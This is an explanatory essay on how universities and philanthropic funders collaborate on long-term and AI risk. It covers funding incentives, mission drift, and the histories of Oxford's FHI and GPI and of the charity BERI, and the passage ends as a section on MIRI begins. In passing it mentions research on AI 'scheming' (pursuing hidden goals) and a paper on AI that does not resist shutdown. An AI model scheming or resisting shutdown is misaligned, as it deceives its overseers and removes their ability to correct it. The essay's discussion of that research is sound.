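# How academic researchers and mission-driven organisations work together on long-term risk

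## What each side wants and how they work together

Since the mid-2000s, university researchers and organisations that aim to reduce long-term risks have shared institutes, grants, papers and funding calls. A long-term risk is one whose worst outcomes would affect humanity's prospects over generations, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some are also existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

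Mission-driven organisations and academic researchers differ in who judges their work and by what standard. A mission-driven organisation is a nonprofit, foundation or institute that chooses its research by how much it expects the work to further a stated goal. Academic researchers follow their own curiosity and answer to colleagues in their discipline, who review their papers. Some people belong to both groups, and a professor can care about preventing a pandemic as much as anyone at a charity does.

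### The rewards on each side

A university hires and promotes people mostly on how other specialists judge their publications. The main reward is tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only in unusual circumstances. Tenure gives researchers a freedom that few other employers offer. A tenured philosopher, for example, can spend ten years on a question that nobody else thinks worth asking. Researchers have less freedom before tenure. They have a few years to build a record in journals that their discipline respects, so it is risky to choose a topic with no journals, senior referees or advertised posts. Reviewers assess whether a paper is sound and new, and have no particular reason to consider whether it made a war less likely.

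Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder in this area, known as Open Philanthropy until November of that year, compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further money would help). The two sides differ most plainly on neglectedness, which gives a foundation good reason to enter a field but an assistant professor good reason to stay out. AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, was a neglected field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likened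 academics' suspicion of these researchers to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

The organisations, for their part, often cannot observe the results they work for. A programme against lead poisoning can measure lead in people's blood. For a goal like lowering the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants helps less, and its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Campos and Schiff similarly argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that donors get little feedback on whether their strategy works, because some of the harms they fear from AI may appear only in the future. An organisation in that position depends heavily on judgement, so it has reason to seek other people's as well as its own.

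### What each can offer, and what each risks

Universities can supply that judgement, along with specialists in related subjects and students who may work in the field in ten years. They also bring public trust. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. A small nonprofit cannot assume that people will have the same confidence in it.

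Outside scrutiny can also catch overinterpreted results and duplicated work. Some of the best-known recent AI safety work concerns "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer observed that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of those papers, that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon, and that worried people tend to read too much into odd behaviour. The group compared the work to research on ape language fifty years ago, when enthusiasm exceeded the evidence. Specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) keep rediscovering methods their field already has. A referee from that field could have pointed this out before publication.

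Academic review can be very bad in machine learning, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long for work at the frontier. Overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, a major conference, added a long statement against the practice to its ethics page. Organisations probably gain much more from academic scrutiny in some disciplines than in others.

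Mission-driven organisations offer money, speed and focus. They can keep a team on one question without asking it to teach. They can also help with administration, for example by hiring a programmer or renting computing time when a university's own procedures would take months. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an extreme example of speed, a first grant of $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

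Funders attach conditions to their grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, states in *Research Grants 2025* that it caps indirect costs, the share that goes to buildings and administration, at 10% and will not pay staff to teach. Many universities charge government funders far more than that for indirect costs, so a department that accepts such a grant may have to cover the difference. The academic risks more than the department does, because they can become dependent on one source of income and face doubts from colleagues who think the topic or the donor is disreputable. The organisation may wait years for a result, see the academic's interests change, or have its name attached to a conclusion it thinks is wrong. If it has placed its staff inside a university, it also has to follow the university's rules.

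### Forms of collaboration

Six arrangements recur, and many collaborations mix them:

- An embedded institute is a mission-driven research group that is legally and administratively part of a university, as the Future of Humanity Institute was at Oxford.
- With a grant to a laboratory, an outside funder pays an academic team that keeps its own leader, staff and place in its department.
- In a joint paper, researchers from both sides write together and put their names to the same claims.
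- With commissioned work, the organisation sets a question and pays an academic to answer it.
- Under outside administrative support, a separate charity hires assistants, buys equipment or handles payments for a university group.
- In a joint funding call, several funders announce a topic together and invite researchers to compete for the money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a funding call of the last type. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits can apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones.

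The type of funding affects who decides what to study. A professor with unrestricted funding, which they may spend on any of their work, is free to pursue a surprising result, but one doing commissioned research has to finish that first.

### Mission drift

Mission drift is a gradual move away from an organisation's stated goal, for example towards work that is easy to fund or publish. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose that a charity wants to make engineered pandemics less likely and hires scientists from universities. The scientists may want to return one day, so they need papers. They also hear back from a journal within months, but get no such feedback when a pandemic is prevented. Over the years, the charity picks tidier questions that referees will like but that are less relevant to the decisions health ministries have to make, even though each choice looks reasonable.

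Some organisations avoid this by ignoring journals altogether. According to Transformer, Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Ignoring journals keeps referees from interfering with an organisation's mission, but it also means losing their criticism.

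Academics also drift towards topics that somebody will pay for. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that their colleagues had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students need advisors, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, more harshly attributed the topic's popularity to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and like-minded grantmakers. Transformer reports both remarks, which come from people who know the field well but include no count of who changed topic or why. Demand from students would also produce much the same pattern as money from funders.

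Funders openly set the boundaries of a topic. In a call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving rules out work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. Another of its calls, worth $10–30 million, covers AI and health in poorer countries but excludes projects that mainly build new AI tools for particular health outcomes (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Funders are entitled to set such limits, but a labour law scholar who studies AI can adjust a proposal so that it touches on catastrophe, and after three such proposals it may be hard to tell whether the research question is the scholar's or the funder's.

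Alexander Berger, chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against strategic funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He also wants his staff to take more responsibility for whole problems, and admits that the two aims are in tension.

### Selection and redirection

Agenda influence is any effect an outside organisation has on which questions academics study, whether or not it also affects their answers. It can happen through selection, where a funder supports people who already study its topic, or through redirection, where the funder gets others to change topic.

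In a hypothetical discipline of 200 scientists, ten study volcanic eruptions large enough to ruin harvests, and each writes two papers a year on the subject, for a total of 20. If a foundation pays for replacement teachers so that each of the ten can write three papers a year, the total rises to 30 by selection alone. If the foundation instead persuades five of the other 190 to switch to eruptions, and each writes two papers a year on them, the total also rises to 30, but by redirection, and the subjects those five left lose ten papers a year.

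The number of papers grows equally in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the recipients published before the grant.

Selection can shift the balance of a literature even when no scientist changes topic or opinion. Suppose four of the original ten think the danger is large, six think it is small, and the foundation funds only the four. If the four go from 8 papers a year to 12 while the six still write 12, the worried scientists' share of the papers rises from 40% to 50%.

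Funders in this area use both redirection and selection. Open Philanthropy explicitly aimed to redirect researchers with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, its 2025 call for roughly $40 million of projects. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics to apply, and noted that many researchers had already switched into the field. Tsimerman's institute has the same purpose. Open Philanthropy's large renewals for groups already working on AI risk, such as the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, are closer to selection.

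### Effective altruism and the main funders

Much of the private money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Campos and Schiff attribute the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011, and trace the ideas to an interest in clearer reasoning, more efficient charity and the long-run future of civilisation. The movement lost standing when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main backers, received a 25-year prison sentence for cryptocurrency fraud. It accounts for a small part of global health charity, but according to Transformer it dominates AI safety, partly because it entered the field early and partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest. An academic who dislikes the movement's ideas therefore has few other places to apply for funding.

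Coefficient Giving is by far the movement's largest institution in this field. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but only part of that went to long-term risk. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years.

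Estimates of Coefficient Giving's AI spending depend on what they include. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reported more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups working on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Coefficient Giving's own figures are newer and much larger. It reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical AI safety, security and field-building, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. For technical AI safety only, Berger's letter reports a rise from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures cover different categories, so they need not conflict. The growth was faster than Coefficient Giving foresaw, since in March 2026 it still thought its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

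The online digest *AI safety funder bulletin* lists it alongside the other large funders. Many of the digest's figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Money mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Adviser to large donors |
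| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Money from Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

Counting the digest's smaller funders, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the total in 2025 and should supply a little over half in 2026. The money can also go outside universities, and the biggest recent grants that Coefficient Giving lists went to independent organisations: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research group; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

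Some of the new money comes from the AI industry, whose risks it would pay people to study. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Anthropic has since listed at $1.5 trillion, KSL reports, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price. Stan's worry applies more to that future money than to today's, most of which still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, although he was also an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved that stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it, a spokesperson said. Not all of the promised money is for AI safety, and many Anthropic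 employees cannot sell most of their shares until next spring.

### Five questions for any collaboration

Who chose the question? A funder may have written it, or may have found an academic who was already asking it.

It matters who paid for the research and whether the researchers could have found the money elsewhere. A funder has much less power over them if it is one of ten willing funders than if it is the only one.

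Control over publication affects which topics researchers choose as well as whether their finished papers come out. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when researchers there expected the company to block a paper, they wondered why they should start the project. A nonprofit with a veto over publication could have the same effect on academics.

Work on long-term risk can end if a university closes an institute, a foundation declines to renew a grant, or a tenured professor loses interest.

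Another question is what each side gained and lost compared with what it would have done alone. This is the hardest of the five to answer because the papers a professor would otherwise have written do not exist.

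## Two institutes inside Oxford University

Oxford University has housed two institutes for research on humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 and tried to keep the ordinary demands of academic life away from its staff. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, instead sought acceptance from philosophers and economists by publishing in their journals. FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025.

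The fullest account of FHI is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there almost from the start, and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Tom Ough's article in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, adds interviews with former staff, some of whom blame FHI itself. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, so most of the testimony comes from FHI's side. *Asterisk* also receives money from FHI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

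### FHI's first decade

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Sandberg finds it surprising that FHI ever started, because academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

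In FHI's first progress report, in 2006, Bostrom described an "opportunistic" agenda. He chose questions that researchers could analyse and where new insights would most help humanity navigate its future. The staff hoped to find neglected topics, show that progress was possible, and pass each topic on once others had taken it up.

At first they could only partly work this way. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", meaning that other academics could recognise them as contributions to a known field. They sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. The pressure also affected hiring, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels and had to understand a candidate's work.

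FHI's first major project was ENHANCE (2006–2008), an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford group, handled the part on cognitive enhancement. The researchers wrote the reports that the EU required and set aside some time for the questions they cared about more.

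This was only partly mission drift. Bostrom had long belonged to an online community that wanted to radically improve human biology, and human enhancement was one of FHI's main interests in those years. Around 2010 its staff concluded that the topic would probably matter less than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them moved on, even though academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement.

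The insurance work, for which the funder chose the question, looks more like drift. Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), noticed that the industry relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes. If a shared model underestimates hurricanes, every insurer that uses it will charge too little for hurricane cover, and they may all get into trouble after the same storm. Amlin and FHI studied the problem and produced a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford group. According to Ough, FHI had to do the work because it had taken Amlin's money, though Sandberg found it fascinating.

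A shortage of private donations could also make itself worse. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, a member of FHI explained that without enough private donations "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing less relevant work. The commenter feared that private donors would see that work and take it as a reason not to give, forcing FHI to seek still more academic money.

The researchers were productive under these conditions. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Academic publishing could also serve the mission. When AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences, partly to persuade them. Sandberg believes that this helped to make technical AI safety a credible field.

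Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter became FHI's best-known book, *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about AI systems far more capable than people. A researcher under contract to deliver the original book would have had to cut the chapter down.

Sandberg lists the following large sources of money:

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
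|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| Martin School at Oxford | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Programme on future technology |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | About £1m | Mostly general donations |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | Research, new staff and scholarships |

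He estimates that 60% of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His breakdown has no category for public research money, although the EU paid for ENHANCE. FHI's funding was therefore probably a little more varied than he states, but the school still supplied most of it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

In 2017 and 2018 Open Philanthropy promised FHI up to £14.9 million, more than three times what the other funders in the table had given since 2005. Sandberg describes this money as unrestricted and says it let FHI expand wherever its staff thought they could make the most difference. Staff could now start their own groups within the institute. FHI set up teams on biological risks and on population ethics (the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist), and its AI governance team grew to be the largest.

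FHI also began to train newcomers. The Research Scholars Programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, and a separate scheme paid for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. The doctoral scheme funded students whose work already fitted FHI's interests, so it did little to change what they studied. The scholars' programme left more room for that, because its founders thought most job applicants' interests were too narrow and wanted to broaden them. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, who had no duty to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way.

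The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a gift of "up to" £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures committed £6 million of it up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. FHI could choose its topics but needed the faculty to process its appointments. A large part of the grant remained unspent because, according to Sandberg, the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. He does not say how much was left.

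### How relations with the faculty broke down

An institute inside a university normally cannot employ people or hold money in its own name. FHI's grants and appointments went through the Faculty of Philosophy, whose staff were used to managing philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and change topics as the world changed. He told Ough that the faculty, by contrast, would fill a post in ancient philosophy and expect to fill the same post again 40 years later.

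The faculty and FHI also valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, and that FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The mismatch grew when FHI attracted donors who asked for less in return. When Amlin and the EU were funding FHI, its staff had needed to satisfy outsiders with conventional results. They had much less need to do this with Open Philanthropy's money, and the faculty may have seen less to be proud of.

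Small tasks took a lot of effort. FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into an account they could use, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days. An administrator jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford".

Hiring was harder still. FHI existed to combine disciplines, but Sandberg reports that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. The university's requirements also favoured people with conventional academic careers, such as postdoctoral researchers from elite universities. He says this sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

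Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Bostrom recalls that by 2019 or 2020 there were more rules, limits and procedures, and he now wishes he had closed FHI then.

Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. The forecasts could have warned governments about a second wave, although nobody can know how accurate they would have been or who would have acted on them.

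In 2020 a freeze on hiring and fundraising began at FHI. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Ough says the university did. All the former staff Ough spoke to believed it was meant to throttle the institute. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions, but the freeze still hurt it badly.

Such a hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute built like FHI. Because Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates, but FHI also had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. If no one new arrives and only 30% of contracts are extended, an institute of 40 people shrinks to 12 within three years.

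FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. The faculty could reasonably have seen it as a donor trying to change how the university ran one of its own departments.

The AI governance team left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, also resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's ideas but called him a poor delegator who put his own research before FHI's relationship with Oxford. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some allies, but it reached the faculty against his wishes. Bostrom thinks the letter was well meant but set FHI back administratively by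 about a year.

By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Its senior operations manager, Tanya Singh, left that month. She had sometimes worked 22-hour days, and the part-time administrator the faculty lent FHI covered only a fraction of her hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email Bostrom had written in 1996. In it he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He released the email first, with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and former staff told Ough that the university would not discuss FHI's future with them, because that was a matter for the director.

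The senior staff considered four solutions: a separate chief executive, a move to one of Oxford's colleges, a transfer to the Faculty of Physics and full independence. None of these happened. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this. The senior staff were also reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

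### Oxford's side of the dispute

Oxford has never publicly explained in detail why it closed FHI. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, that it decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognises the institute's important contribution. Bostrom reports a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. When he asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

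Lack of capacity is a believable reason. By the end of the 2010s FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A faculty office that had to check such a group's contracts, travel and spending could easily fall behind without any hostility. Lack of capacity explains the freeze on fundraising less convincingly, since new grants could in principle have paid for more administrators, though they would also have brought more staff to manage.

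FHI was also difficult to host. Its staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's email system, and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. Each offence was trivial, but the faculty had to deal with them and got little it valued in return. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he became founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

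Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and social relationships to form a stable bond with its faculty, and that it seriously misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. He recommends finding friendly people inside the host institution who can explain each side to the other. He also thinks FHI somewhat failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew.

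Former staff make a strong case that the faculty's procedures damaged FHI's research, but a weaker one that the faculty intended the damage. The delays and the freeze are consistent with a faculty that was hostile, overwhelmed or out of patience. Oxford has not published the internal records that might settle the question. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI for many years, said in a speech at its farewell gathering that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough.

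### An outside charity for university administration

Some of FHI's troubles had a fairly cheap remedy. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that does free administrative work for university groups that study existential risk. According to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with some of the money given for work with particular organisations.

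BERI's first partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human values. When the centre held its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the centre a web developer. Smitha Milli, the student who had been running the centre's website, said the developer usually completed requests the same day and left her more time to learn about AI.

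BERI (2017) explained in a funding proposal why a small charity could do such things faster. It had few rules about what it could buy. It could try several contractors on short projects before hiring one for longer, usually after a trial of about two months. It could also pay engineers to build and test software, work that does little for a young academic's career. The proposal asked for $403,890 for a year and a half and listed roles from machine learning engineer to illustrator.

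In a 2023 call for applicants, BERI offered to buy equipment, software and food, provide a taxi account, and hire experts for research support. By January 2024 the service had grown to 37 university groups, with a full-time core staff of only two. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups that year.

In January 2022 BERI published the results of an anonymous survey of people it had helped. It asked 58 people, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their time, and that BERI's involvement had slowed down about 1%. These figures are encouraging, but they come from people who received free help and had to guess what would have happened without it. BERI had also chosen mostly people it had helped recently, and about half of those it asked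 did not reply. Respondents could still probably judge practical matters well, such as whether a laptop would have arrived on time without BERI's help.

FHI expressed interest in BERI's help as early as 2017, and BERI's *Mission* (2021) names it as a collaborator. FHI closed despite BERI's support. An outside charity can hire a web developer or a team of software engineers like the ones Kulveit wanted, but it cannot appoint a researcher to a post at Oxford, admit a doctoral student, extend a university contract or lift a hiring freeze.

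Researchers can also lose BERI's help when they move. One respondent to its survey lost access to the service on leaving a research group and had to transfer the project's administration to another organisation. BERI also slightly influences which research gets done. In 2017 its director reviewed every request, considering its likely impact and whether someone else could do the job. The charity supported only people working on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that area. Academics whose questions BERI considers unimportant must still wait for the university to help.

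An institute that relies on such a charity may also neglect its relationship with its host university. If the charity books the flights and pays the contractors, the institute's staff have less reason to learn the faculty's rules or get to know the people who apply them. BERI is most useful to a group that is on good terms with its university but is held up by slow administration there.

### The Global Priorities Institute

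The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was closer to what a university expects. It studied how to do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. While it was open, it described its work as "foundational academic research" and said that it gave priority to contributions that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to make. It still wanted academics to accept those contributions by their usual standards.

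Open Philanthropy also supported GPI. In one pair of grants, it gave £2,395,000 for operating costs through the university and a charity called Effective Ventures Foundation. It counted this funding as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, the institute held 20 academic workshops in seven years, and also two series of public lectures and a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. It also ran an economics programme for people about to start a doctorate. The 14 placements listed in the history include Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. If these people remain interested, they can pursue the institute's questions in ordinary departments.

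Its publication list has well over 100 entries. The institute's own philosophers published in leading philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Several papers concern problems in comparing very large or infinite amounts of value. Others are closer to policy, such as one on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. Elliott Thornley used decision theory, the study of rational choice, to ask how an AI system could be useful without resisting shutdown.

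GPI relied more on outsiders in economics. The papers on its list from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the most prestigious economics journals, are all by affiliates with posts elsewhere. One affiliate, Charles Jones, wrote on whether economic growth can continue with a falling population. The publication list doesn't show whether GPI led affiliates like him to change topic or whether they became affiliates because they already studied it.

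In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt proposed a loose network of academic economists who would hear about research and funding opportunities and sometimes attend workshops. She also wanted more empirical work, since the institute's economics had mostly been theoretical, and planned to expand into psychology and AI. Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. Professors who join such a network can keep their tenure and stay at their home universities, which pay their salaries, but the institute has little control over what they study next.

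GPI also published criticism of ideas that many of its supporters held. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and work to prevent extinction is central to it. While working at GPI, David Thorstad wrote several papers disputing parts of the case for longtermism. GPI lists his *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), in *Ethics*. He also challenged the idea that AI systems will soon improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.

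A short calculation shows the main idea of *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. It has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it does, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. That gives an expected four centuries. If a great effort halved this century's risk to 10%, the expected number would rise to 90% of five, or 4.5, a gain of half a century.

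With a risk of 2% per century, humanity would last another 50 centuries on average if it survived this one. Halving this century's risk would raise the expected number of future centuries from 49 to 49.5, again a gain of half a century. A higher risk therefore does not make the same proportional reduction more valuable, and even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century. Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Survival now would then be worth far more, but they have to show that such a fall is likely.

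This argument is relevant to a funder that pays for work on catastrophic risks, yet Thorstad could make it in leading journals while working at an institute that Open Philanthropy supported. Another GPI researcher and an affiliate also argued in a paper that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. GPI's researchers evidently had real freedom to reach their own conclusions. A funder could still influence which questions they studied, since even a philosopher who spends years finding faults in longtermism is working on longtermism.

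The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. In its own history, GPI gives no reason for the closure and says only that interested researchers will continue many threads of its work. Without more information, there is no basis for attributing the closure to the Faculty of Philosophy, the funders or a decision by GPI's own leaders.

### Drift, independence and survival

FHI's mission statements roughly show how it wanted to appear over time. In 2005 it hoped to become "humanity's best effort" at understanding its long-term prospects. By 2008, when money was short, it made the more generic promise to bring "excellent scholarship" to big questions. After Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2017, it said it explored what people could do now to ensure a long and flourishing future. Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. FHI's choice of projects partly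 supports this, since it dropped its work on enhancement and insurance when it could afford to.

GPI risked drifting in a different direction, towards questions that suit referees. But it chose foundational research from the beginning, so a highly theoretical paper could be exactly what it intended. Its publication list alone cannot show whether its staff would have chosen more practical questions if they had not needed to satisfy journals. Finding out would require comparing what they published with the projects they considered and rejected.

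Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. He argues that researchers need years of stability to work on a subject before it becomes fashionable. The 2018 gift partly supports him, because FHI could not spend much of it. But the gift also gave FHI more freedom over its topics than it had ever had, and this did not prevent its host from imposing a hiring freeze within two years. One institute's experience is also weak evidence for a rule about funding, and economists have tested the effects of longer grants on many more researchers.

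A funder in the same position could ask the university for commitments before it pays. They might agree on how many people the institute may hire, how long an appointment should take, who will pay for the administrators, and what happens to unspent money if the institute moves. The university could reasonably ask for something too, such as a say in who directs the institute or a promise to follow university rules on travel and spending. These talks would be tedious, but both sides would learn early whether they could work together.

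Academic acceptance did not keep GPI open for long. Ough mentions GPI as a comparable institute that had survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy, being "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible". But GPI closed about 15 months after FHI, having lasted seven years to FHI's 19. Publishing in good journals may well have helped GPI at Oxford, but an institute also needs money, leaders and its university's continued support.

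The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford in 2021 and continued operating after both institutes closed. Leaving gave its staff control over hiring, but they lost the standing of belonging to the university. FHI's remaining researchers valued that standing too much to follow them.

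## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and academic review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has never belonged to a university, so no faculty could freeze its hiring, and its researchers could work on problems that no academic department recognised. But few academics had any reason to read the results, so donors who wanted to judge the quality of the work needed another way to do it.

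Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mainly publicised the dangers of advanced AI through essays and conferences. In 2013 they renamed it and shifted their focus to mathematical research.

### The mathematics of idealised agents

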